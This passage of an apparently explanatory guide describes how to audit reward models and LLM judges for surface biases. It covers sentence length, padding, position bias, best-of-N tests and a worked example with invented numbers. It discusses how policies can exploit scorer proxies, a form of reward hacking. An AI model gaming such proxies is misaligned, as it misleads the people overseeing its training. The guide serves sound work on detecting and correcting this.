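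People should judge whether the meaning changed in each pair and which version is better for the intended readers. Automated checks may miss changes in meaning. Chen and colleagues had a language model pad sentences with phrases such as "as is well known", which look empty but assert something new. In 67.4% of the first 46 pairs, most annotators thought the claim had become stronger or weaker. Rewriting the instructions three times did not solve the problem, but a program that screened out such phrases reduced the figure to 10.9%. Without the annotators, a judge that correctly scored the two versions differently because of the new claims would have seemed biased about length.

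The set should also contain edits that make the content worse, such as a wrong dose or a missing warning, to check that the scorer lowers the score for them.

### How many pairs

Suppose a scorer picks the version with longer sentences in 60% of all possible pairs. We want an 80% chance of detecting this preference, using a two-sided test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time when the true figure is 50%. The required number of pairs is

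$$n = \frac{\big(1.96\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} + 0.84\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4}\big)^2}{(0.6-0.5)^2} \approx 194.$$

The values 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the 5% false-alarm rate and the 80% chance of detection. Detecting a rate of 55% instead of 60% takes about 780 pairs, because halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of pairs needed.

These pairs must be independent. Four edited answers to the same prompt provide less information than edited answers to four different prompts. With $m$ pairs per prompt and a correlation of $\rho$ between their results, the number of pairs needed grows by a factor of $1 + (m-1)\rho$. With four pairs per prompt and a correlation of 0.3, that number rises from 194 to 369.

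Testing many features also raises the chance of a false alarm. Wang and colleagues used a Bonferroni correction at one stage of their search, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of features tested. With ten features, detecting a 60% preference would then take about 330 pairs per feature.

### Step 4: Run best-of-N with rising N

A preference that a scorer shows on edited pairs may have no practical effect. Wang and colleagues point out that a policy may never learn to exploit a bias if the text that triggers it is very unlike what the policy normally writes. For example, best-of-N cannot select for triple spaces between words if no draft contains them.

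A developer should generate perhaps 64 drafts per prompt, let the scorer choose the best of 1, 4, 16 and 64, and track every surface statistic of the winners alongside their quality ratings. The smaller sets can come from the same 64 drafts, so they require little extra computation. The quality ratings must come from people or tests that are independent of the scorer. A statistic that keeps rising after quality has levelled off or begun to fall is a warning sign that the scorer is using it as a proxy for quality.

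Best-of-N can only choose among texts the model already writes. Reinforcement learning can make rare kinds of text common, so a scorer that passes this test still needs checking during training.

### Step 5: Repeat by topic, language and group of writers

An average can hide a preference that appears only in some cases, such as the preference for lists that Wang and colleagues found in how-to guides. Results on one benchmark also may not hold on another. In tests by Norman and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 judges on MT-Bench, whose labels are human preferences, but 20th on JudgeBench, whose labels depend on correctness.

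For other languages, the developer needs statistics suited to the language, since the weights in the Flesch-Kincaid formula were fitted to English. Writing style also differs between groups of writers. If people writing in a second language use shorter sentences, a scorer that rewards long ones will give them lower scores for the same content. ETS recommends choosing groups based on the concerns each test raises instead of using one standard list. Every group needs enough pairs, so it makes sense to start with the groups the scorer could harm most.

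### Step 6: Correct the scorer and look for a substitute

After correcting a scorer, the developer should repeat the tests on new pairs for every feature, not only the corrected one, because the scorer may now rely on something else or the correction may have gone too far. RewardBench limited the length of correct responses to try to control for length. Chen and colleagues point out that this reversed the bias instead of removing it, so the benchmark favours shorter responses. RM-Bench instead includes every pair at three levels of style, and its labels were the hardest of the four sets to predict from surface features.

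### Step 7: Repeat when the scorer or the policy changes

Norman and colleagues warn that companies sometimes update the models behind a commercial judge without telling users. Rescoring a fixed set of edited pairs every month would reveal many such changes without new human labels. A new policy requires more work, because it may write in ways the old pairs don't represent. Chehbouni and colleagues also ask developers to plan for when they will retire a judge.

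### A worked example with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. A health service wants a reward model to choose the best of 64 drafted answers to questions about medicines. The answers must be correct and make sense to adults without medical training. The service decides in advance to reject the reward model if the answers it chooses lower readers' scores on comprehension questions by more than two percentage points.

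On 2,000 ordinary pairs, surface statistics predict the reward model's choice 74% of the time and the human choice 61% of the time. Two independent groups of people agree on 80% of pairs, so the noise-free human figure would be

$$0.5 + \frac{0.11}{\sqrt{0.6}} \approx 64\%.$$

Noise explains only a small part of the gap. Words per sentence has a much larger weight for the reward model than for people, so the service makes 200 edited pairs each for sentence length, word difficulty and padding.

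| Version with | Reward model picks it | People pick it |
|---|---|---|
| Longer sentences | 66% | 45% |
| Harder words | 34% | 29% |
| Padding | 41% | 36% |

For sentence length, the reward model and people disagree on 102 pairs. The reward model picks the longer sentences in 72 of these, and people pick them in the other 30. If both preferred longer sentences equally strongly, the split would be close to 51 each. The actual split is about four standard errors from even, so chance is a poor explanation. The five-point gaps for harder words and padding could easily be chance.

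Next, the service runs best-of-N and gives the winning answers to readers.

| N | Words per sentence | Grade level (FKGL) | Answers without errors | Comprehension score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.0 | 9.6 | 84% | 71% |
| 4 | 18.5 | 10.2 | 88% | 72% |
| 16 | 19.7 | 10.6 | 90% | 70% |
| 64 | 20.5 | 10.9 | 91% | 66% |

The reward model is good at avoiding errors, but with 64 drafts, comprehension falls by five points, plus or minus two. The service rejects the model for this use. When the service repeats the test by topic, comprehension falls by eight points for drug interactions and two for storage instructions.

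The service retrains the reward model on edited pairs that differ in sentence length. The model now picks the longer sentences in only 47% of new pairs, but it picks the harder words in 48%, up from 34%. With 64 drafts, the winners average 17.4 words per sentence, close to the starting level, while syllables per word have risen from 1.57 to 1.67. Their grade level is still 10.9 and their comprehension score is 67%, so a team that checked only sentence length would have wrongly concluded that the problem was solved.

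After a second round of retraining on both kinds of pair, 90% of the answers selected by best-of-64 have no errors, and the comprehension score is 72%. The service accepts the reward model for choosing among up to 64 English answers about medicines. It would need another audit before using the model for reinforcement learning or in Spanish.

### Questions from the readability debate

The conditions that Bruce and colleagues set for readability formulas also make good questions about a scorer.

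An audit includes checking whether the text was written to please the scorer. A developer who validates a reward model on ordinary answers and then trains a policy against it has changed the conditions of the validation, as a publisher does by editing texts to fit a readability formula.

An audit can check whether the readers of the scored text match those on whom the developer validated the scorer, since preferences from software engineers may be a poor guide to what patients need. The readers' purpose matters too, because someone who is skimming may want headings and bold text that would distract someone reading a story.

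A measure that works on average can be wrong about a single text. Bruce and colleagues give the example of *Don't Forget the Bacon*, a children's book with a grade level of 2.7 on the Spache formula. Some fourth-graders find it hard because they have to work out when the boy in the story is rehearsing his shopping list and when he is trying to discover what went wrong with it. Similarly, a scorer with a modest error rate may be good enough to compare two language models over thousands of answers but too unreliable to decide one student's mark.

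### Why agreement among judges is weak evidence

If three judges are each right 75% of the time and their errors are independent, their unanimous verdicts will be right 96% of the time. Suppose instead that they all follow the same proxy on 40% of pairs, where it is right half the time, and judge the other pairs independently with 92% accuracy. Each judge is still right about 75% of the time, but their unanimous verdicts are right only 77% of the time, so agreement adds almost nothing. In a study by Corsi and colleagues, the models that marked university assignments shared errors of this kind, and their combined mark was no more accurate than the best single model's at any of the three universities.

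Judges can also agree because they were all given the wrong question. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a study designed to count false claims by AI agents. Its judge counted any statement that conflicted with the facts, so an agent that reported a teammate's mistake could be counted as making a false claim itself. Three capable judges reproduced the error when their labels were scored in the same way.

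A single judge can also agree with itself and still be biased. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B nearly always repeated its verdicts (a reliability of 0.992), yet it favoured one of the two answer positions about 69% of the time. They recommend swapping the order of the answers, repeating each test at least three times, and correcting the judge's agreement with people for chance.

They also report that agreement with MT-Bench's human labels was 79–85% before correcting for chance but only 0.38–0.51 afterward, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The correction for chance can't explain the whole drop, because with three possible verdicts and a chance rate of one third, 85% agreement would become about 0.78. The rest probably comes from ties, which the uncorrected figure leaves out, so an audit should state how it treats ties.

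Some statistics used to evaluate a judge mostly reflect the texts it marks. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark 180 short science answers against ten-point checklists. A standard reliability coefficient was 0.522 for Claude's verdicts and 0.523 for error-free ones. In simulations with the same error rate, changing how much the answers varied in quality moved the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68. Comparing Claude's verdicts with the correct ones was more useful. It showed that Claude gave credit for 10.4% of the points that were missing and overlooked only 0.1% of those that were present.

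### Cost and the choice of human reference

Human judgments will probably be the main cost of an audit. Testing four kinds of edit, with 200 pairs each and three people judging each pair, takes 2,400 judgments, or 80 hours at two minutes each. Starting with surface statistics saves money by narrowing the list of features people need to judge. An LLM judge can also screen pairs cheaply, but if it shares the scorer's proxy, it will approve the pairs that need attention.

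The human raters should resemble the intended readers, except where the question needs expertise. A pharmacist can check whether a dose is right, but a patient can better show whether the instructions make sense. Rotou and Rupp (2020), in *Evaluations of Automated Scoring Systems in Practice*, say that an evaluation must also examine the quality of the human scores. Human votes can be influenced by the same proxy the audit is testing for, which Chen and colleagues could not rule out for MT-Bench.

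For reading level, measuring what readers understood is safer than asking which version they prefer. People may choose a text because it sounds expert and then fail to follow it. Comprehension tests take longer than votes, but the service in the example needed them only for the best-of-N winners, not for every edited pair.

### Features nobody thought to list

Edited pairs can test only the features that someone has proposed. To check whether the list is incomplete, a developer can train a second surface model on short sequences of characters, including spaces and punctuation. If this model predicts the scorer's choices much better than the listed statistics do, the list is missing something. This test could detect triple spaces, for example, though it may also pick up words related to the content.

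A developer may find other features to test by reading the pairs on which the scorer and people disagree most strongly, or by running an automated search like that of Wang and colleagues. Their search covered only one family of reward models because calls to the LLM judge were expensive. They think it probably did not miss any obvious and widespread bias, but rarer ones could remain. A developer should therefore keep reading samples of the policy's output throughout training, since the policy may learn to exploit a scorer preference that no one has thought to test.
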